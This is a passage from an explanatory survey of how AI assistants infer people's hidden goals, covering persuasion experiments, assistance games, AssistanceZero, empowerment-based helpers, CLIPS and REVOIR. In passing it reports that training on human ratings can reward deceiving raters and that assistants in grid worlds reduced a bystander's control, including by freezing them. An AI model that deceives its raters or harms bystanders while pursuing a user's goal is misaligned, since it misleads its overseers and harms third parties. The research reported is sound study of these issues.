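An assistant might get people to accept its suggestions without knowing what they want. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a game to separate persuading people from knowing what they want. A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. There are nine facts, one for each proposal's effect on each of three things, such as the safety of language models or the speed of their development. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. The target will choose the persuader's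 proposal after learning two particular facts, but will choose a different one after learning everything.

In one condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, while in the other this was hidden and the persuader had to ask. In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered information and ignored rhetoric. In the second, people played the target using values the researchers assigned, and in the third, they used their own values. The table shows how often o3 and human persuaders succeeded.

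| Target | Hidden: o3 | Hidden: people | Visible: o3 | Visible: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did well when it was shown what the target knew and wanted, but no better than chance (about 10%) when it had to find this out. In this hidden condition, human persuaders asked an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts, often including some that worked against it. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relied on associations between visible cues and behaviour, while people planned using a model of what the target knew and wanted.

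With human targets, o3 did at least as well as people in the hidden condition, although it asked hardly any questions, averaging 0.4 per game in the second experiment. In that experiment, the information o3 revealed would have persuaded the program in only 2% of games. The figure for human persuaders was also 2%, so they too seem to have stopped planning carefully when their target was a cooperative person.

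The first experiment is good evidence that o3 struggled to find out and use hidden information, but weaker evidence about why. Moore and colleagues point out that limits on memory or multi-step planning could produce the same result, and that the program was an unusually unhelpful conversation partner. In the third experiment, o3 could see the target's values in only 18 games, so the 94% figure is imprecise.

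Some later models plan better, at least when nothing is hidden. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform people, though its success varied more with the setting. The characters never acted on their own, so GPT-5 didn't have to work out what anyone wanted.

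*EnactToM* (2026) compares how well models answer questions about other agents' minds with how well they act on that information. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro averaged 63.3% on the questions and 6.7% on the actions. On the standard tasks, it scored higher on the actions (39.2%) than on the questions (27.5%), so neither score reliably predicts the other. A designer who wants to know whether an assistant understands its users should therefore test it on people with unusual aims rather than rely on how often users accept its suggestions.

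### How far the analogy with human guessing holds

People playing Block Words seem to think of a few words and check them against the moves. Language models can do something much like the first step. Their training text describes far more kitchens, jobs and hobbies than any one person has experienced, and they can suggest goals without labelled examples.

A hybrid has a real check on its hypotheses only if the part that scores them makes different mistakes from the part that proposes them. In the Block Words model, the letter patterns that suggest goals and the planner that tests them make different kinds of mistake. In AutoToM, the same language model proposes the hypotheses and estimates the likelihoods. If it seldom associates dragging a chair with changing a light bulb, it may leave that goal off the list, and would probably give it a low score even if it were included. LIRAS provides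 a more independent check, because its likelihoods come from a planner.

Language models that answer alone don't always check their guesses either. *DialToM* (2026) reports a blind comparison of 50 pairs of reasoning traces from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on a task that involved predicting how conversations would continue. In these traces, Gemini more often tested an option against everything known about the speaker's mental state, while GPT-5 often stopped at an option on the right topic. One would expect this difference if Gemini checked its guesses more often, though written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer.

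Small errors in the likelihoods can also compound across actions. Suppose two goals explain each of five actions equally well, but the language model rates each action as twice as likely under one of them. The odds on that goal become 2⁵ = 32 to 1, so the system is 97% confident in it when it should be 50% confident. Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that AutoToM's likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar, which is when a small bias matters most.

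Extreme probabilities are another danger. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models had to predict where a character with a false belief would look for an object. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the place that fitted her belief and 0% to the object's real location, however much reasoning effort it used. That is sensible for a character in a simple story, but real people forget and make slips. If a model gives an action zero probability under a person's true goal and the person then takes that action, Bayes' rule permanently eliminates the true goal.

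The wording of a question can also affect a model's accuracy. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues reworded their apartment questions to describe the same kinds of search in other settings, such as a spaceship or a medieval castle. An untrained 70-billion-parameter model scored between 66.6% and 70.5% depending on the setting. Correcting it with a trained 8-billion-parameter model reduced the variation, but a smaller corrector was less reliable. With one 4-billion-parameter version, accuracy on goals fell from 73.7% in the apartment to 64.0% in the castle. A designer can test for this sensitivity by describing the same behaviour in several ways and treating disagreement between the model's answers as a sign of uncertainty.

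None of these studies measured how often language models fail to propose unusual goals. The risk is plausible because common goals appear more often in text, and people have the same weakness, as their trouble with "chump" showed. One safeguard is to include "something else" as a hypothesis. Suppose it starts with a probability of 5% and gives every action a likelihood of 0.1. If the friend carries the chair out of the back door, which has a likelihood of 0.01 under each listed goal, the probability of "something else" rises to 34%. This doesn't identify her goal, but the system can use the increase as a signal to propose more goals or ask her.

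## Assistants trained to help with a goal they cannot see

An assistant that infers that a friend probably wants tea still has to decide whether to fill the kettle, wait for more evidence, or do something that would be useful whatever she wants. Researchers study this decision as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share one reward function that only the person knows at the start.

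### The rules of the game

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define an assistance game by these parts:

- a set of states S, such as where everything in the kitchen is
- two sets of actions, Aᴴ for the human and Aᴿ for the assistant (R stands for "robot")
- a set of reward parameters Θ, one of which, θ, encodes what the person wants and is hidden from the assistant
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players receive after they act
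- a rule for how actions change the state, a prior over starting states and θ, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1

The players try to maximise the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount γ makes later rewards count for less.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studies an early version of this problem, in which the person is part of the environment and acts by a fixed rule. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person a second player, who may act differently to teach the assistant.

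In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, but the robot doesn't know θ. If θ is 0.52 and she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips learns only that θ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she hardly cares which she gets and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. An assistant that assumes people act as if nobody were watching would miss what such a choice is meant to teach it.

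Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exponentially reduced the computation required and dropped the assumption that the person is rational.

Most practical systems simplify further by fixing a human model, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), which gives the probability of each human action for each possible θ. The assistant can then infer θ by inverse planning, but it must also choose how to act. In the kitchen example, after the friend opened the fridge, the probability that she wanted tea was 0.3 and the probability that she wanted a snack was 0.7. Suppose that fetching a plate earns a reward of 1 if she wants a snack and −1 if she wants tea, so its expected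 reward is 0.4. If clearing the counter earns 0.5 in either case, the assistant should do that first, which helps her even while her goal is uncertain.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person's best strategy generally depends on what the robot currently believes, which a fixed model of the person usually leaves out.

Many chatbots learn from human ratings of their responses instead. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can reward deception, because raters can be fooled, and that it gives a system little incentive to stay uncertain or ask questions. In an assistance game, deceiving the person doesn't increase the reward, because the reward depends on what she really wants. This holds only if the training process can score the result against her true goal.

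### Looking one step ahead

Fern and colleagues proved that planning the best help is computationally hard (PSPACE-complete), even when every action has a predictable effect. They also found that a short-sighted assistant can do almost as well as one that knows the goal, if wrong help does no harm and the person accepts any help that suits her goal.

Such an assistant always offers the help she is most likely to want. If she does something else, that action had a probability of at most one half. When each goal determines her next action, every miss eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. The expected number of misses is at most the entropy of the goals, which is log₂ of their number when all are equally likely. With eight equally likely recipes, the assistant misses at most three times on average.

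Fern and colleagues tested simple strategies of this kind on 12 graduate students. Their assistants started by assuming that users were roughly Boltzmann-rational and, where computation allowed, adjusted to each person. In a game about walking through doors, the assistants saved 51% to 55% of the actions an ideal player would need without help. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In a cooking game with eight recipes, the better assistant saved 64% and took about a hundredth of a second per action. In simulations of the door game, searching further ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62% but took 84 times as long.

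### Building a house without seeing the plan

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a game with too many goals to list, so they built one in Minecraft where the goal is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible house plans. A person sees the plan and builds the house block by block in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. The assistant sees the person's actions but not the plan. It can move, place blocks and break them. A correct block earns 1 point, and a block placed where the plan has empty space loses 1.

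They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a network's choices according to the rewards that follow. PPO learned to build houses when it could see the plan, but hardly helped when it couldn't. The shared reward depends on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the plan sometimes loses a point. Most guesses are wrong early in training, so the easiest thing to learn from the rewards is to build nothing.

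AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, and uses one neural network with four outputs:

- how promising each action looks
- how much future reward to expect
- the probability of each block type at each location in the plan
- the probability of each possible human action

The last two outputs supply what a chess program gets from the rules of chess. To choose an action, AssistanceZero simulates a possible move, samples a human response from its predictions, and estimates the reward by averaging over possible plans. If it gives a location a 70% chance of being stone and a 30% chance of being empty, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The simulation continues until it reaches a situation not yet considered. The network then estimates how promising that situation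 is, and AssistanceZero uses the result to update its estimates for the earlier moves. After 100 such simulations, it favours the actions it explored most. Training then teaches the network to suggest those actions directly.

Predicting the plan is much easier to learn than acting well from noisy rewards, because the simulation can provide the right answer for every location. But prediction alone isn't enough. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained their best PPO assistant to also predict the plan, the share of the building work it did fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. The benefit probably comes from using the predictions to plan the assistant's actions.

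The next table shows averages over 1,000 games with a simulated person and new houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Ordinary PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when it acted straight from its network without searching. The network had evidently learned the results of search during training, as in amortised inference. Memory mattered far more than searching while acting, since a version that couldn't remember earlier steps built nothing useful.

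### Which simulated person to train with

An assistant that trains with an unrealistic partner may learn to help only that partner. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight models of human behaviour. Two learned to build efficiently by reinforcement learning, and one was close to Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses over a total of 18 sessions. The other three started from the imitated behaviour and used search to favour actions that earned more reward.

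The table includes the versions trained on all 18 sessions. Prediction error measures how improbable each model rated the actions of real people building alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (roughly Boltzmann-rational) | 12.2 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 2.0 | 75% |
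| Real people | – | 80% |

The efficient builders worked much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. The imitators predicted single actions well, but their small errors accumulated, so they built more slowly than real people. Adding search brought their speed close to that of real people. Assistants trained with these search-based imitators performed best, and those trained with the two efficient builders performed worst. Assuming that people act efficiently works well for interpreting a walk through a maze, but a person can build a house in many orders, and a model given only the goal has little basis for choosing among them.

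### Tests with real builders

Sixteen people then built a house five times each, once for practice and once under each of four conditions in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with a network trained to imitate an expert helper. Nobody told them which assistant they had. On average, they rated helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 for AssistanceZero, 4.0 for the expert, and 1.7 for the imitator. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants particularly liked how it learned from corrections, often removing the remaining wrong blocks after a person broke one or two.

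This is good evidence that training with a simulated person can produce help that real people value, but weaker evidence that assistance games beat other ways of training. The imitator learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings to improve it. They did not test an assistant trained on human ratings, because a single action, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge without knowing what comes next.

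Like human observers, AssistanceZero uses learned recognition and limited search. It can also take actions that suit many goals, such as digging out a foundation once the person has marked its outline. But it keeps about 11,000 probabilities, one for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations, instead of generating a few candidate houses and checking them. It also doesn't represent false beliefs, since the person can always see the plan.

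The assistant needs little computation to help someone once it is trained, but training took about 8.2 million simulated steps, with up to 100 possible continuations explored at each step. Training required few recordings of people, but it also required a collection of complete houses.

### Why so many goals were learnable

The figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans makes the problem sound harder than it was. Real houses have straight walls, matching corners and roofs, so a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest. If all the plans were equally likely, seeing 100 blocks would reveal nothing about the next one. The plans' entropy would be about 1,329 bits, so the limit that Fern and colleagues proved would allow about 1,329 misses, while the simulated person needs only about 200 actions to build alone. This comparison is rough because the proof doesn't cover games where wrong help does harm.

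The form of the reward was also known in advance. Every correct block earned the same number of points, and the points were added together. The assistant never had to infer whether the person cared more about the roof or the windows, and it could calculate the expected reward from separate probabilities for each location. A holiday plan is different, because a good hotel is of little use if the flight arrives a day late.

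Finally, the researchers had example goals to train the assistant on. They took both the training and the test houses from a collection of houses that people had built in an earlier study, so the test houses were new to the assistant but similar to many it had seen. The study didn't test whether the assistant could help build a bridge, or help a builder who changed her mind halfway.

### Helping without inferring the goal

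Where example goals are scarce, an assistant could try to increase what the person is able to do, whatever her goal. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, do this by maximising effective empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions affect what happens later:

I(aᴴ; s⁺ | s)

This is the mutual information between her action aᴴ and a future state s⁺, given the present state s. Suppose she is equally likely to turn left or right, but a box blocks the left-hand door. She ends up in the right-hand room either way, so the mutual information is 0. The assistant can help by moving the box, without asking which room she wants. Each choice then leads to a different room, and the mutual information is 1 bit.

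Myers and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward for a Boltzmann-rational person. One assumption is that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen. People's actual goals are far from evenly spread. Most people in a kitchen want a meal or a drink, and hardly anyone wants to spill the milk.

They tested the method on three layouts of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated human partner. The table shows average scores.

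| Layout | Empowerment | Reward inference | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

Empowerment did best every time, but the method it was compared with, which inferred rewards, was never much better than random actions and was far worse than them in the cramped room. The results therefore show that empowerment can help, but not that it beats good goal inference.

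Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant. Without using ratings or labelled goals, they trained it to complete code only while the next words are predictable, so that the programmer makes the real decisions. A language model estimates how likely each continuation is, and the training example stops before the combined probability of its tokens falls below a threshold, which was 1/16 in their study with people. At that threshold, a suggestion can run for 26 tokens if each has a probability of 0.9, but a single token with a probability of 0.05 ends it.

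Eighteen programmers compared this assistant with an untrained one limited to 20 tokens, and 78% said they preferred the trained one. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. Their ratings of how relevant the suggestions were did not differ significantly. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, where much of the code is routine. The method depends on goals more than it seems to, because a language model can predict the next line only if it has learned what people usually try to do in such programs.

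An empowering assistant can get in the way of someone who wants fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that can travel to fewer places on holiday after deciding to have a child. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage them for that reason. Someone also has to decide whose options count. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in small grid worlds, an assistant that empowered its user reduced a bystander's control over events in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do.

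An assistant that inferred the user's goal was no safer. It reduced the bystander's control in 49% to 61% of layouts, and in 96% when it could freeze the bystander in place. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. When they trained an assistant to empower both people equally, the bystander often did better, but the user earned significantly less reward.

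### Language-model assistants

Language models don't reliably infer hidden goals without special training. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) describes a test in which a person tells a robot to put one block on another, but also wants a second pair of blocks stacked and another block in hand. Models had mixed success at naming all the goals, possibly because they often added goals the person didn't have.

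Training a language model the way Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero requires example goals, a simulated user and a way to score the result. They suggested using written task descriptions as the goals, one language model as the user and another as the judge. For programming, a designer could score the code with hidden tests, which would reward the assistant for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed.

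Several 2026 projects have built parts of this. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts with a detailed description of an image and removes some details. The assistant sees only what is left and earns reward for the missing details it recovers from a simulated user, who may run out of patience. The removed details serve as the right answer, as the Minecraft plans do, so nobody has to label real users' goals. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) uses simulated users' hidden beliefs and goals to produce better example responses. The assistant learns from those responses but doesn't see the hidden information when it helps someone.

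*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that assistants did better after training with simulated users that had learned from human data than with language models told to play a user. Using a larger model significantly improved only the simulators that had learned from human data, probably because larger models write more fluently but don't, on their own, behave more like real users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes how to train such a simulator by reversing recorded conversations, so that the model learns to write the user's messages. The simulators were most useful when given only a general aim rather than a full specification.

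*DiscoverLLM* (2026) considers cases where the person may not know θ. People often begin a task, such as writing a story, without a fully formed goal, and find out what they want by reacting to drafts. The paper trains an assistant with simulated users who do the same, and rewards the assistant for helping them form an intention. This training increased satisfaction and made conversations more efficient, including with real users.

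*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that plays the game without any training. A language model proposes a few things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The assistant then looks one step ahead to decide whether to act or ask a question. This is close to how people seem to play Block Words, except that a language model, rather than a planner, checks the guesses.

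## Instructions, corrections and questions as cheap evidence

An observer watching a stranger through a window has to infer a goal from actions the stranger chose for other reasons, but someone who wants help has a reason to make her goal clear. A few words may be enough, and she can also correct a mistake or answer a question. This takes very little effort from the assistant but some from her, so she usually says less than the assistant would need if it took her literally.

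### Reading a short request

Suppose there is a red mug, a red bowl and a blue bowl on the counter, and a friend says, "Pass me the red one." Taken literally, her request fits both the mug and the red bowl. But if she had wanted the mug, she could have said "the mug", which fits only one thing. No single word picks out the red bowl, so the red bowl is the better guess. Pragmatic inference is working out what someone means from what they said and what they could have said instead.

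Rational speech act theory turns this reasoning into a likelihood. *PleaSQLarify* (2026), which applies the theory to database queries, gives the speaker's rule in this form:

P(u | m) ∝ exp(α × U(u, m) − C(u))

Here u is what she says and m is what she means. U measures how well her words distinguish m from the alternatives, C is the effort of saying them, and α sets how strongly she favours informative words. This is the same Boltzmann rule, applied to words instead of movements.

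In the example, suppose she can say "red", "blue", "mug" or "bowl", all equally easy, and α = 1. Let U be the logarithm of the probability that a literal listener would pick the right object. If she wants the mug, "mug" gets a weight of 1 and "red" gets 1/2, so she says "red" one time in three. If she wants the red bowl, "red" and "bowl" get equal weights, so she says "red" half the time. With equal priors, a listener who hears "red" can infer that she wants the red bowl with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33) = 0.6.

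The effort term explains why people are brief. They often start with a minimal description and add detail only if the listener seems unsure. Saying "the red one" and occasionally adding "no, the bowl" takes fewer words than giving a full description every time.

### Instructions as part of a joint plan

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) combines this kind of inference with inverse planning. Its system, CLIPS, helps a player in a two-player version of the gem puzzles. In one puzzle, the player asks for a red key when there are three. CLIPS infers from her movements and request that she wants the yellow gem, and fetches the key she needs to reach it.

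CLIPS assumes that the player has a plan for both of them, including the steps she wants the assistant to take. It models her instruction in three steps:

1. Take the next few actions in the joint plan and keep the ones worth mentioning, such as picking up keys and unlocking doors.
2. Choose a few of these at random to form a command.
3. Use a language model to estimate how likely someone is to express that command in the words she used.

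Many commands could lie behind the same words, so CLIPS adds up the probabilities for all of them. It then combines her words and actions using Bayes' rule:

P(g, π | words, actions) ∝ P(g, π) × Πₜ P(uₜ | sₜ, π) × P(aₜ | sₜ, π)

π stands for the joint plan, g for the goal, and Πₜ for the product over all steps. At each step, uₜ is what she says (possibly nothing), aₜ is what she does, and sₜ is the situation. The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions because, if CLIPS counted them as evidence about her plan, it might stand still for a while and then infer that she wants something she can get without help.

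CLIPS chooses how to help by calculating how much work would remain to reach each goal after each possible action. It picks the action that leaves the least work on average, weighting each goal by its probability. For example, suppose the player asks CLIPS to open a red door, but there are two red doors, and two gems are equally likely to be her goal. Opening the first door leaves 6 steps to either gem, while opening the second leaves 4 steps to one gem and 14 to the other. The averages are 6 and 9, so CLIPS opens the first door, even though it doesn't know which gem she wants.

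The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 gem puzzles with four possible goals and 25 simulated household problems with 6 to 12 possible goals. In one household problem, a person puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant must infer that she wants three of each. In the table, "correct help" is the share of chosen help that was optimal, and plan lengths are relative to CLIPS.

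| Method | Gems: probability of true goal | Gems: correct help | Gems: plan length | Household: probability of true goal | Household: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal instructions | – | 0.65 | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | – | – |
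| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – | – |

One instruction revealed much more about the goal than the actions before it. Guessing among four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, and actions alone raised this only to 0.31. However, the researchers wrote the problems and varied how much the words and actions revealed, so the size of the difference partly reflects their choices.

The human figures come from 100 people in the United States, with 50 judging each gem puzzle. CLIPS correlated with their average judgements at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for help. A typical participant's correlation with the average was lower, at 0.85 and 0.87. GPT-4V did badly, but it was a 2023 model that saw only the last frame of each animation, so its score is a poor guide to how newer models would do.

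The helpfulness tests were easier for CLIPS than helping a real user would be, because the simulated player followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes. CLIPS also needs every possible goal listed in advance, and it can't ask clarifying questions.

### Goals that change during a conversation

Someone who wants to bake a cake might ask an assistant to buy ingredients, then mention that the cake is for 12 people, then add that it can't contain dairy. No fixed list of goals would have included that exact combination. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games to cover such requests. In an open-universe assistance game, the single hidden reward parameter becomes a set of goals written in ordinary language. The set can grow, shrink or change, and the reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

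Exact inference is impossible here, so their system, GOOD, uses language models to approximate it. After each round of conversation, it proposes new sets of goals, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest. In one version, the language model compares many pairs of sets and judges which set in each pair is more likely. Each win adds two to a set's points for wins, and each loss adds two to its points for losses. A tie counts as one win for both sets if both are likely, or one loss for both if both are unlikely. A set with 6 points for wins and 2 for losses scores 6/8 = 0.75. A set with 30 and 10 also scores 0.75, but GOOD treats that score as more certain. It acts on the sets with high and fairly certain scores, and may ask the user about the others.

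Ma and colleagues also tested pairwise ranking on its own, with 30 multiple-choice questions. When the correct answer was among the 20 candidates, pairwise ranking chose it every time, while asking a language model for the most likely candidate gave the correct answer 59% to 63% of the time. When a language model had to generate the candidates, pairwise ranking fell to 33%, about the same as the other methods. As in Block Words, checking the candidates carefully can't identify the correct answer if it isn't among them.

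In grocery shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that kept no list of goals, though at a higher cost per round. Language models played the users and did most of the scoring. GOOD also scored much higher on how easily a judge could trace its actions to its goals, but the scoring rules explicitly penalised systems that showed no goals.

### When one action is enough

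People can also show their goals through their actions, as in the paperclips and staples example. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows when a single action can completely reveal the goal. In its example, a person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person will place the third block and the robot the fourth. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

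Suppose the robot gives shape A a prior probability b, and the person puts her block at the side. Someone who wants A always does this. Someone who wants B and isn't thinking about the robot does it half the time, since she can place her block in either position. Bayes' rule then gives A a probability of 2b / (1 + b), and assuming that people are more rational can't raise it. If b is 0.2, the result is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and builds B, and a person who wants A can't prevent this.

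Now suppose the person thinks about how this robot would respond. If she wants B, putting her block on top is safer because it rules out A, while putting it at the side would leave the robot unsure. A robot that expects her to reason this way can therefore treat a block at the side as a clear signal for A. The signal takes her no extra effort, because someone who wants B is equally happy to place either block.

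The paper proves that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies under two conditions. Each goal must have signalling actions that no other goal shares, and using them must not leave the person worse off. The robot can check the conditions and find the signals in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the numbers of human and robot actions. The first condition is demanding because it requires at least as many actions as goals. In Block Words, for example, no single move could distinguish 800 words. The proof also assumes perfectly rational players, and the paper tested the method only in calculations with the two shapes, not with people.

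### Deciding whether to ask

When neither words nor actions settle the goal, the assistant can ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their system for making this decision REVOIR. It compares the value of asking with the value of acting:

V(ask) = E[VoI(question) − C(question) − C(answer)]

V(act) = R(act) + E[VoI(action) − C(correction)]

E is the expected value and C is the cost of each message to the user. VoI, the value of information, is the reward the assistant can expect from acting after hearing the answer or correction. R(act) is the expected reward of acting now, minus the cost of the action. If the user can't correct the assistant, only R(act) remains in the second formula. REVOIR asks only if V(ask) is higher.

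Suppose a friend asks for a hot drink, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants tea and a 40% chance that she wants coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Asking "tea or coffee?" reveals which she wants, but asking and hearing the answer subtract 0.1 in total, so V(ask) = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Making tea straight away has an expected value of 0.6. If she can exchange the tea for coffee, at a penalty of 0.2, then V(act) = 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.92.

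| Situation | V(ask) | V(act) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% tea, no corrections | 0.90 | 0.60 | Ask |
| 60% tea, a correction costs 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | Make tea |
| 60% tea, a correction costs 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Ask |
| 95% tea, no corrections | 0.90 | 0.95 | Make tea |

Many assistants instead choose the question that most reduces their uncertainty, which can waste the user's time. Asking whether she wants the blue mug or the white one might remove a lot of uncertainty, but the answer doesn't help if she would be just as happy with either.

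### What REVOIR gained

One test involved cooking tasks in a simulated household. Each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served before food. The table shows the percentage of new users' preferences that each assistant satisfied and the average number of questions it asked. All the assistants used the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
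|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Reasons step by step | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, with example users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with roughly 44% for the fine-tuned assistant, while asking about a fifth as many questions and needing no training. For the users who appeared in its examples, the figures were 58.8% and 44.1%. REVOIR achieved this even though it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other assistants could ask as they went along.

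Much of the gain came from how REVOIR represented the user. When each hypothesis was a complete set of preferences and there were no example users, REVOIR satisfied 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as step-by-step reasoning. Giving each preference its own probability raised this to between 49% and 52%. AssistanceZero likewise keeps separate probabilities for each location in a house.

The other test used ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several versions. With a small language model and a generous word limit, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions on average when its first answer was final. When users could correct it, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, with about the same accuracy. But with the tightest word limit, allowing corrections slightly raised the total number of questions and corrections, from 1.9 to 2.2.

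Agents that relied on general reasoning did not learn to make this trade-off by thinking longer. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't improve consistently. They suggest that it spent the extra effort on composing a better answer instead of considering whether to ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) similarly reports that language models could recognise ambiguous questions but rarely asked for clarification, and asked even less when given retrieved documents.

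Asking isn't always the best response to ambiguity. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often answered several interpretations at once, for example by listing the actors from different versions of a film. These answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. An assistant can cover several goals this way when answering a question about films, but not when ordering furniture.

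Language models simulated all of REVOIR's users. In a small check of the film-style questions, people agreed with the simulated user about whether the final answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations. REVOIR still did well when the simulated user gave unhelpful replies, such as "just go with your best guess", a fifth of the time. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on customer-service tasks and found the simulated users too cooperative. They gave complete information early and seldom objected to mistakes, which made the assistants look more successful than they were with people.

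These differences could make REVOIR work better or worse. Real people may give vaguer answers, which would make its questions less useful, but they may also correct it more readily. The choice of simulator also matters, since Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an assistant's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user.

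### When people are not teaching

An assistant that expects people to teach can read too much into careless behaviour. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and watches a person to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take either route, but someone who is teaching the robot will walk on the grass to show that it is allowed.

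Suppose a robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that grass is allowed, and then the person takes the pavement. A robot that takes her behaviour literally lowers the probability to 0.33. A robot that assumes she is teaching lowers it to 0, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If she wasn't thinking about the robot, the second robot has become certain that grass is forbidden, which she never meant to convey.

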